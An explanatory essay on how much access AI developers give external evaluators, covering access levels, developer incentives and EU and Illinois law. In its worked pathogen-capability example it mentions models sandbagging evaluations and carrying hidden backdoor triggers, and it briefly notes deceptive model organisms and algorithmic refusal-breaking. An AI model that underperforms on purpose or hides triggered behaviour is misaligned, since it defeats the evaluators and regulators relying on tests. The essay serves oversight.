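# How Mandatory External Evaluation Shapes the Information AI Developers Share with Evaluators

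## What can a developer show an external evaluator, and what can it hold back?

In an external evaluation, people outside an AI company test its model or examine its safety practices. The practice developed around "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The companies that make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have commercial reasons to judge their own products favorably, and misjudging a model that can write cyberattacks or explain how to grow a pathogen could cause great harm. Most of this testing has so far been voluntary. Laws and codes of practice have begun to require it, but a developer that must give evaluators access can still control how much they see in many ways.

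### Who takes part

The developer trains the model and, if it keeps the model closed, runs it on its own servers and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface (API). The external evaluator tests the model. Some evaluators are private organisations, such as METR, which measures how much work models can do unaided, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals nobody gave them. Others are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have both tested models before release.

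The developer usually orders the evaluation, though a regulator could also do so. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the company's reasons for using outside tests, which are to support its safety claims, catch blind spots and build trust. People who read the results do not test the model themselves and must rely on the evaluator's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as such readers.

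Unlike an open-weight model, which anyone can download and study, a closed model stays on its developer's computers, and before release there is no public version to test. An external evaluator therefore needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer sets the terms. Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and outcome. Some evaluators also depend on developers for funding. Public promises do not bind developers much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot that followed appeared much more restrictive.

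Suppose an evaluator has to determine whether a new closed model could help a person with ordinary laboratory training produce a dangerous pathogen. The answer the evaluator can give depends heavily on what it is allowed to access.

### From chat window to training data

The usual terms for an evaluator's access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. Black-box access means that the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. For the pathogen question, the evaluator could use a test set, such as a few hundred questions on laboratory procedure that virologists have written and can mark, and could also try to talk the model out of a refusal.

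Grey-box access adds limited internal information or functions, most commonly token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word-fragment (a token) and then drawing one. Imagine a multiple-choice question about a protocol on which the model picks the right option 60% of the time. An evaluator who sees only answers could ask it 100 times and still be unsure of that figure by about ten percentage points either way. With token probabilities, one query is enough. (The saving shrinks for models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning differs from run to run.)

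White-box access is the full ability to inspect and alter the model's internal workings: the weights, which are the numbers set by training that define the model; the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input; and the gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight shifted slightly. With gradients, an evaluator can use an algorithm to search for a prompt that breaks the model's refusals, instead of guessing. To show how activations can help, Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. If a classifier that reads the activations cannot predict whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander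 on those grounds.

An evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights for any of this. It can run whatever analysis it likes through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this arrangement "de facto white-box" access.

Outside-the-box information is everything relevant other than the model itself, including training data, source code, internal test results and what staff say. An evaluator investigating the pathogen question could search the training data for virology papers, or read the developer's own biology tests and concentrate on what those tests missed. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it drew on five passages absent from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

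Papers define these categories differently. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, is one of the better ways to bring out knowledge that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues list it as a white-box technique. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the evaluator also chooses the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. A contract that promises "grey-box access" might therefore include or exclude fine-tuning, the most useful test for the pathogen question.

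### Model, information and time

Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They separate three things that a single label tends to conflate: what the evaluator can do with the model, what it learns about the model, and how much time it has. They use these to define three access levels, each including everything in the previous one.

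| Level | Model access | Model information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries; checkpoints from training; a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse harmful requests; the model's raw reasoning; safety filters the evaluator can switch off | Dual-use topics in the training data and topics left out; the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); the developer's assertions about its own tests; a list of safety measures and how the filters work | At least 20 business days |
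| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model draws tokens; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Tool configurations and run-time settings; detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

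AL1 gives evaluators more access than "black-box" suggests, including a helpful-only version of the model and the ability to turn off filters, neither of which the public has. The paper is not quite consistent about time, since its prose describes AL1 as giving evaluators too little time to design their own tests, while its table sets the same 20-day minimum as for AL2. The levels are based on public information about current practice and, according to the paper, will need correcting.

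*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, already uses the labels AL1 to AL3 differently. It reserves raw reasoning and system prompts for AL2 and above, so two developers could both advertise AL1 access and mean different things.

A developer can share a lot on one dimension and little on another, sometimes for good reasons. A company that worries about leaking its training methods might give evaluators deep access to the model but little information about how it was made. A company with a release date to meet might give evaluators little time and try to compensate by sharing token probabilities, which give precise results from fewer runs. Charnock and colleagues think such compensation only partly works. Even an evaluator who has the whole training set would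 find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, by querying the model. An evaluator with only four days can also make little use of a thousand pages of internal documents.

In its 2025 pre-release testing, OpenAI was generous with the model versions it supplied but less so with time. The US and UK government institutes tested its models for biological and chemical capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI supplied versions with the filters off and a helpful-only or base model, but the longest continuous access any evaluator had was between two and three weeks. Time also varies between evaluators at the same company. In November 2026 OpenAI began taking in embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with, at least in principle, access close to that of an employee. Apollo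 Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working there for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine the company's internal alignment tests.

### Which version, and who may publish

Two more controls affect all three dimensions. One is the developer's choice of which version of the model the evaluator gets. A finished model with its filters on shows roughly what an ordinary user could get out of it on release day, but little about what a determined attacker could get once someone finds a way around the filters. A helpful-only version, which lacks the safeguards, shows the model's underlying ability but not how well the safeguards work. An early checkpoint gives the evaluator more time before launch, but the findings may not apply to the released model if it changes too much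 in the meantime. For the pathogen question, an evaluator would want the helpful-only version to measure the danger and the finished version to see how much of that danger reaches the public.

The developer may also control what the evaluator can publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, with raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

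METR was free to publish anything based only on public information, so under terms like these, the more a developer shares in confidence, the more of the resulting report it can block. Apollo Research negotiated a partial remedy for its own pilot by getting OpenAI to agree that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers at least learn that something is missing.

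### The same question under two sets of terms

Suppose the evaluator with the pathogen question now has AL1 access for one week. That is much less time than AL1 calls for, but it is plausible, since Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less.

The evaluator turns off the filters, loads the helpful-only version and runs its existing tests, since it has no time to write new ones. It reads the model's reasoning to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a refusal. If the model gives competent, correct help with the difficult steps, the evaluator can report after only a week that the model has the ability.

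Failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose the model fails all 300 independent attempts at one crucial step. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, but only for prompts like the ones it used. Better prompts, better software around the model or some fine-tuning might change the result. The model might also be sandbagging, that is, underperforming on purpose, and its written reasoning may not reveal this. The evaluator also can't check what the developer says its own biology tests found. It can conclude only that standard tests over five working days found no sign of the ability. The result could still be a false negative, meaning that the evaluation missed a dangerous capability, and the evaluator has no good way to estimate how likely that is.

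With AL3 access for 20 business days (strictly, AL3 requires more than 20), the evaluator can investigate each of those doubts. It can fine-tune the model on related laboratory material to see whether the score jumps. It can examine the activations for signs that the model represents the right answer while writing a wrong one, and alter them to see whether hidden behaviour appears. It can check whether the developer filtered the relevant papers out of the training data. It can also read the transcripts of the internal tests, which may show that a broken tool caused an apparent failure.

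If the model still fails after all this, the evaluator can say that it probably lacks the ability, and that an attacker probably could not produce the ability by removing the safeguards or doing modest fine-tuning. If the model succeeds, the evaluator can say where the knowledge seems to come from and how hard it would be for a user to reach it.

Both sentences need the word "probably." Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect and that deep access does not by itself make an audit rigorous. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, so the evidence for its value came from open ones. Twenty days is also a short time to examine this much material. Part of the original question can't be answered at any access level. Finding out whether a person at a lab bench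 does better with the model than without it requires a trial with human participants.

### A duty to be tested and a duty to show

Whether a developer must submit to testing and how much it must show the tester are separate legal questions, and a rule can settle one without settling the other. The Next Web reported that, in May 2026, no US statute required evaluation before release and companies could leave their testing agreements with the government at any time. Yet government testers had already worked with unfiltered models under such voluntary agreements. Conversely, a law could make evaluation mandatory, meaning that a binding rule obliges the developer to undergo it, without specifying what access the developer must give. A developer could then comply by issuing an API key for a week. This is a real possibility, since Casper and colleagues found that existing calls for AI audits often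 leave the form of access open.

To prevent a developer from withholding access, a law would need to set a minimum level of access. A minimum that covered only the model would do little, because the developer could meet it in full and still share fewer documents, allow less time, supply a lesser version of the model or restrict the evaluator's freedom to publish.

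## Why might a duty to be tested make a developer share less, or more?

If a law requires a developer to undergo evaluation but sets no minimum level of access, the developer largely decides how deep the evaluation goes. Economists have studied similar decisions by sellers and banks since the 1980s, and their work supports arguments both that developers would share less and that they would share more. These theoretical arguments describe a developer's incentives, not what any AI developer has done under a binding rule.

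### The case for sharing less

A company that needs an external test before it can sell a new model has a reason to limit the evaluator's access if the regulator accepts any external test. Deeper access makes the evaluator more likely to find any serious flaw in the model, and the company may then have to delay the release, retrain the model or pay a penalty. If the model passes, the company gets the same permission to sell whether the evaluator spent a week prompting the model or a month working on its internals.

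A company that volunteers for testing mostly wants people to believe its safety claims. Informed readers believe a deep test more than a shallow one, so giving evaluators deeper access can bring a bigger reward. Under a duty, the main reward is permission to sell, which is the same at every depth unless the rule specifies otherwise. This difference is the best reason to think that the duty itself could reduce sharing, beyond the caution that companies show anyway.

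Casper and colleagues describe that caution, though they are writing about audits without a legal requirement. A thorough audit could expose weak performance, vulnerabilities or careless risk management, and so damage the developer's reputation or make it liable. The fear of lawsuits applies especially to outside-the-box information, because an internal test report in an evaluator's hands is one more copy that a plaintiff's lawyer might obtain. (Legal protection for shared records could reduce this fear.)

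Companies also worry about leaks. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, and both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control." One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property. A developer may therefore have to withhold some of that information to protect its intellectual property.

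### What the industry has asked for

Casper and colleagues state that industry actors have lobbied to limit external auditors to black-box access. Their example is Google, which told the EU in 2021, while the AI Act was still a draft, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call Google's claim unsubstantiated. However, the example is narrower than their statement, because Google was objecting to handing over source code, and a company could withhold its source code and still let an auditor examine activations.

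In early 2026 the European Commission consulted on draft rules for its own evaluations of general-purpose models. The draft listed API access, source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access the developer's own employees have. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response from a technology trade association, asked the Commission to treat API access as the preferred method and any access to the model as a last resort. BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted to delete source code, weights and employee-level access from the list. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the broad powers.

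These are trade associations' negotiating positions, so they are weak evidence of what any one developer would do. Some of the objections are also more about theft than scrutiny. BSA pointed out that weights are valuable targets for hostile states and criminals, and it would accept testing in secure environments that the developer controls, which could in principle include white-box work. But it wanted evaluators to be allowed to "inspect" the system's state but not "modify" it, which would probably stop them from altering activations to look for hidden behaviour.

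### A model of the developer's choice

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *a* be the level of access that the developer gives. Its expected payoff is

U(a) = (1 − p·d(a))·V − p·d(a)·L − K(a)

where *p* is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *d(a)* is the chance that the evaluator finds the flaw if it exists, *V* is the value to the developer of passing, *L* is its loss if the evaluator finds the flaw, and *K(a)* is the cost of giving access.

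*K* includes staff time, but for a frontier developer the risk of leaks is probably the larger part. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), cites a business group's estimate that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars," a small fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model. *K* is above zero even for black-box access because outsiders can use an API to extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of the model.

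Suppose p = 0.2, V = 50 and L = 100. A black-box evaluation finds a flaw 30% of the time and costs the developer 1, while a white-box evaluation finds it 70% of the time and costs 6.

| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the evaluator finds a flaw, p·d | 6% | 14% |
| Expected value of passing | 47 | 43 |
| Expected loss from a finding | 6 | 14 |
| Cost of access | 1 | 6 |
| **Payoff, U** | **40** | **23** |

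The developer is 17 better off with black-box access. Only 5 of that comes from the cost of access, and the other 12 comes from the greater chance that the evaluator finds something. So in this example, even perfectly secure and cheap tools for white-box testing would not change the developer's choice. Heavier penalties for flaws would make the problem worse. If L doubles to 200, the payoffs become 34 with black-box access and 9 with white-box access, because the developer suffers the larger loss more often under the deeper test.

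The gap also depends on how much the extra access helps the evaluator. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model the networks could access. For measuring how differently a classifier treated two groups, deeper access mattered less than more data and computing power, but it was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported false responses. A developer facing only a fairness audit therefore has little to gain by withholding access. Developers have the strongest incentive to withhold it on questions where it would help the evaluator most.

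Two changes to the model can make white-box access the better choice for the developer. The first is to raise the value of a white-box pass above about 70, while a black-box pass is still worth 50. The extra value could come from customers, insurers or a regulator that grants wider permission to sell.

The other change is to include the developer's loss when the evaluator misses a flaw that surfaces after release. With these numbers, the chance of a missed flaw is 14% after a black-box test and 6% after a white-box test. The developer prefers white-box access if it would lose more than about 212 from the later discovery, roughly twice what it loses if the evaluator finds the flaw first. This calculation counts only the developer's own loss. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the harm would fall on other people, and the company could not pay damages beyond its assets and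 insurance. Even enormous harm to society might therefore not give the developer enough reason to grant white-box access.

Developers that trust their models will choose the white-box test for a smaller reward. A developer that is certain its model has no serious flaw prefers that test if passing it is worth more than 55. A developer that puts the chance of a flaw at 50% needs a pass to be worth about 104. If a pass were worth 80, only the confident developer would offer deep access. Readers could then infer something about how confident a developer is from the access it gave, if they knew how much that was.

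### The incentive not to know

A developer also influences how much there is to share, because it decides which internal tests to run and what to write down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers in safety-critical industries have a perverse incentive to suppress written records of danger. Lawyers commonly advise companies against putting such things in writing, because an opposing lawyer could show a jury, for example, an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible defect. The paper cites the example of *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the case about fires in the Ford Pinto, which Ford lost after communicating risks internally.

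This incentive can affect whether a company does certain research at all. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) discusses work on "model organisms," which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it. If a company can be shown to have known how its products could be unsafe, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when something goes wrong. Evidence that models can deceive might also lead to new regulation. The paper presents this as an analysis of incentives and does not report that any company has dropped such research.

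A duty to share internal results could strengthen the incentive not to test. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a safe model and nothing for an unsafe one, and consider both equally likely. The developer must publish whatever it knows. If it doesn't test, buyers pay the average, 50. If it does, it gets either 100 or nothing, which also averages 50, minus the cost of the test, so it has no financial reason to test. If it could hide bad results, and buyers couldn't tell whether it had tested, testing would be profitable, but the public would see only the good results.

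Mandatory external evaluation avoids part of this problem because the evaluator runs the tests. But evaluators use the developer's internal results to decide what to test, and a developer can comply fully with a document-access rule by making sure it has few documents and handing over all of them.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that a well-designed rule would reverse the incentive. If a developer must document how it manages risks, and courts and the public can examine the documents, a poor record becomes a liability, so the developer has a reason to do the work properly. I see no reason to doubt this for records that a rule names in advance.

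It is harder to apply to tests that nobody thought to require, because an evaluator can't easily notice that the developer didn't run them. A developer also can't avoid learning about all of its model's dangerous abilities. It has to measure what the model can do in order to improve and sell it, so it will learn about dangerous abilities that overlap with useful ones, such as finding software vulnerabilities. It can more easily avoid studying whether the model deceives people.

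### Why silence might count against a developer

The main argument that developers would share more comes from two economics papers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples who may stay silent about the contents but may not lie. Buyers can see that a box has room for 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three." Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly found that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

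Economists call the result "unravelling," because one seller after another stops benefiting from silence. Suppose that four AI developers know their models would score 90, 80, 40 and 30 out of 100 on a deep evaluation. Each can allow the evaluation and publish its score for free, and customers value a model at the score they expect. If nobody publishes, customers value all four models at the average, 60, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. Customers then value the other three at 50, so the developer with 80 publishes too. Customers now value the remaining two at 35, which gives the developer with 40 a reason to publish. They can then work out that the last developer has 30.

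Unravelling evidently did not work this well for AI in 2024. If it had, a law against lying would have been enough, and nobody would have needed to make evaluation mandatory. Casper and colleagues noted that every publicly known external audit of a leading closed model had been black-box, and took this as a sign that existing incentives had failed. Some evaluators have had deeper access since then, but developers still withhold a great deal.

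One likely reason is that disclosure can harm the developer. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that such harm can stop unravelling partway. Suppose a deep evaluation lowers each of the four developers' payoffs by 15 points, mostly through the risk of leaks. The top two still gain by publishing. The developer with 40 would be left with 25, less than the 35 it gets by staying silent alongside the weakest developer, so it stays silent and customers can no longer tell those two apart.

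Sometimes a developer has no evidence to show, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose again that disclosure is free, but a random half of developers have no deep evaluation because no evaluator was available in time. Customers can't distinguish them from developers that are hiding bad results. If the same four scores are equally common, customers would value a silent developer at about 52, so one that knows its score is 30 gains 22 points by saying nothing. An AI developer's claim that no evaluator was available is quite believable, because few evaluators have had white-box access to any closed model.

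Customers may also fail to value a model less when its test was shallow. If nine customers in ten value any "externally tested" model at 60, the developer with a score of 90 raises its average valuation only from 60 to 63 by allowing a deep evaluation, and that gain of 3 doesn't cover a cost of 15. Even careful readers can't adjust for a shallow test if the contract between developer and evaluator keeps the terms of access secret.

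Deep evaluations are also hard to explain. Grossman limited this part of his argument to facts that sellers can communicate and buyers can check at negligible cost, such as a diamond's weight. His contrasting example was a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need years of medical training to understand. An analysis of a model's activations is much closer to the doctor's research. Grossman argued that when buyers can't check quality but can see whether a product breaks down, a full warranty can take the place of disclosure, and buyers will distrust a seller who offers less. An AI developer could do something similar by accepting liability for specified harms, though after a catastrophe it could compensate victims only up to what it could afford.

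A duty to be tested could help or hinder unravelling, the process in which developers disclose information because others would take silence as a bad sign. If every evaluation report states how much access the evaluator had, a duty lets the public compare all developers and see which ones allowed only shallow tests. But if the public learns only that each model passed, it can't tell which developers gave deep access. Those developers lose the reputational benefit that made deep access worthwhile, and some may stop giving it.

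### An evaluator with a legal right to access

A duty might also increase sharing by making evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill. An evaluator that relies on voluntary access has a reason to be agreeable, because the developer can refuse it access next time. Reuters reported that some experts were concerned that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

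Events in Britain in 2026 showed how uncertain voluntary access is. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. The decision was not purely commercial, since the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from the British testers until a US review, as *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported. In October, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported the UK AI minister's statement that the institute would keep its pre-release access. A British law might have strengthened the institute's position with the companies, but it would not have resolved the disagreement between the two governments.

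Legal backing helps an evaluator less when the developer chooses and pays it. In that case, a duty creates a market in which developers can seek out evaluators that ask for little, and an evaluator that insists on white-box access may lose the work. One commenter quoted by NTIA expected market incentives to favour lax audits and therefore wanted the government to protect auditors' independence. A duty's benefit is clearer when a public body appoints the evaluator or does the testing itself.

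### Publication and candour

Many proposals would have evaluators publish what they find, and research on banks suggests that this could make developers less open. US bank supervisors regularly examine banks and rate them from one to five, but keep the ratings confidential. Prescott (2008) argued in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* that publication would make the information more expensive to collect, even though investors would find the ratings useful and supervisors have already paid to produce them.

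*The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains why a struggling bank becomes more reluctant to share information if its supervisor publishes its findings. A supervisor can't see everything in a bank and relies partly on what the bank reveals. A struggling bank that is candid already has to deal with the supervisor's response, and publication means it must also face the market's reaction. This makes the bank less forthcoming just when the supervisor most needs the information.

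If each bank could decide whether to publish its rating, healthy banks would publish to distinguish themselves, slightly weaker ones would follow, and the weakest would soon be identifiable by their silence. To preserve candour, the law therefore has to stop banks as well as supervisors from releasing ratings. Prescott and Slivinski make an exception for the 2009 stress tests of the 19 largest US banks, because those tests were meant to restore confidence, which secret results couldn't have done.

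Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt disagree with Prescott in *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). They point out that banks have reasons to mislead supervisors even when ratings are secret, so supervisors need penalties either way. They also object that Prescott leaves out the benefits of publication, such as pressure from investors on badly run banks and from the public on slow supervisors. They propose publishing more and raising the penalties for untruthful or incomplete disclosure.

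However, raising penalties can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, the seller discloses less often as the damages rise or as buyers become more likely to catch the seller, plausibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. A fine paid to a regulator would not compensate customers, so the result applies more to private lawsuits than to fines.

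In the illustrative model above, publication increases L, the loss from a finding, which makes black-box access more attractive. But Prescott's argument is about information that only the bank can supply, so it applies well to an AI developer's internal documents and staff interviews and less well to the AI model itself. An evaluator with white-box access can run its own experiments without relying on the developer to be candid, although the developer still has to grant that access.

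Bank supervisors can also act on secret findings by ordering changes or even closing a bank. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can't stop a release, and much of their influence depends on publication. A confidential report would be useful mainly to a regulator with the power to intervene, and if that regulator delayed a launch, the public could guess why. Developers also use many AI evaluations to convince outsiders that their models are safe, much as the 2009 stress tests were used to reassure the public about banks. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for sensitive documents given to a regulator that can intervene, and weak for an evaluation meant to reassure the public.

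### Less sharing, or different companies?

Even after a duty takes effect, the average level of access could be misleading. Suppose three of ten AI companies volunteer for evaluation and give white-box access, while the other seven allow no evaluation. A new law then requires all ten to undergo evaluation, and the seven newcomers give black-box access. The share of evaluations with white-box access falls from 100% to 30%, although no company has reduced what it shares. The fall is a selection effect. The law changed which companies undergo evaluation, and the newcomers are likely to have more to hide or less interest in safety than the volunteers.

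The average can also stay the same when some companies start sharing less. If two of the original volunteers switched to black-box access and two of the newcomers offered white-box access, the share would still be 30%. To find out whether a duty changes behaviour, researchers would have to follow the same companies before and after it takes effect. They would also need to account for other changes over the same period, such as growing fears of theft, which will be hard with so few frontier developers.

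Evaluators can find more flaws even if the white-box share falls. Suppose that flaws are equally common at all ten companies and that the detection rates from the earlier model apply. Before the law, evaluators find 70% of the flaws at three companies and none at the other seven, or 21% overall. Afterwards they find 42%. If all three volunteers cut back to black-box access, evaluators would find 30%, which is still more than before the law. But if black-box tests found only 10% of flaws and all three cut back, evaluators would find 10% overall, less than half of what they found before the law.

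## What access do current and proposed laws require?

The European Union and several US states now regulate frontier AI, but few of their laws require developers to submit to outside examination, and fewer specify what the examiners may see. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but its law entitles the auditor to "materials" and doesn't mention the model. California and New York require disclosure but not an audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give outside examiners stronger rights than any of these state laws.

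None of these laws sets a minimum level of access in technical terms, such as a right to fine-tune the model or read its activations. They rely on phrases like "reasonably necessary," so how much access evaluators get depends largely on who decides what is necessary.

The table covers the rules that are detailed enough to compare. The FRONTIER Act has two columns because it would require an annual audit of large developers and add a licensed verifier for very large ones.

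| | EU AI Act, Article 92 | EU code of practice | Illinois | FRONTIER Act: auditor | FRONTIER Act: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Voluntary code under the AI Act | Law | Bill | Bill |
| Whom it covers | Developers of general-purpose models | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
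| Who picks the evaluator | The Commission | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed bodies |
| Access owed | API or further technical means, including source code | Access that suits the test, which may include activations and gradients; usually at least 20 business days | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same for its assessments, on request and unredacted |
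| If the developer refuses | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No separate fine, but weaker evidence that it complies with the Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, and the report must describe the limits |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish | Summaries, where necessary to manage the risk | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | The same, but officials can challenge redactions |
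| Start | 2 August 2026 | August 2025, with enforcement of the Act from August 2026 | 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first available verifier gets a licence |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and adds further duties if a model poses "systemic risk." The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers may do this themselves, so the Act alone does not require them to hire an external evaluator.

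However, Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this information isn't enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may request access to the model through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code."

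This lets the examiner choose the depth of access. The request must give reasons and a deadline, and the AI Office may first talk to the developer about its internal tests. But if the Commission asks for more than prompts and replies, a developer that offers only those has not met the request. Article 101 then allows a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a developer that ignores a demand for documents or supplies misleading ones. The Commission must protect the trade secrets and source code it receives.

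A developer could still dispute what "appropriate" covers. The draft rules that the Commission put out for consultation in early 2026 would leave little room for dispute, because they listed model weights and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to show how strictly the Commission will use them. Article 92 also allows evaluations without setting a schedule for them, so a developer could go years without one.

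The requirement for routine external testing comes instead from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, and those that don't sign must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined. In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk before releasing it, unless one of two exceptions applies.

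One exception covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the full process. The developer initially makes that comparison itself. The other exception covers a developer that searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and explain to the AI Office why no external evaluator took part. The required search makes this exception harder to use casually.

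The code describes the depth of access in more detail than any of the US texts. It lists things an evaluation team may need, including activations, gradients, token probabilities, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also lists information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. However, much of this applies only "as appropriate," and developers may take the security of the model into account.

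A signatory that wanted to give only black-box access could therefore argue that nothing more was appropriate. That might be a fair argument for a test of whether a model can find software flaws, but it would be much harder to defend for a test of whether the model hides information it has. The AI Office can reject the argument, but it would normally learn of it from the developer's report on the model, when the model may already be on sale.

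The code's requirements are stricter after release. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, developers must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This is more than black-box access, although a developer can provide all of it through an API without exposing activations.

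### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first US law to require audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the earlier laws in California and New York. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

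A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, but doesn't have to test a model. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.

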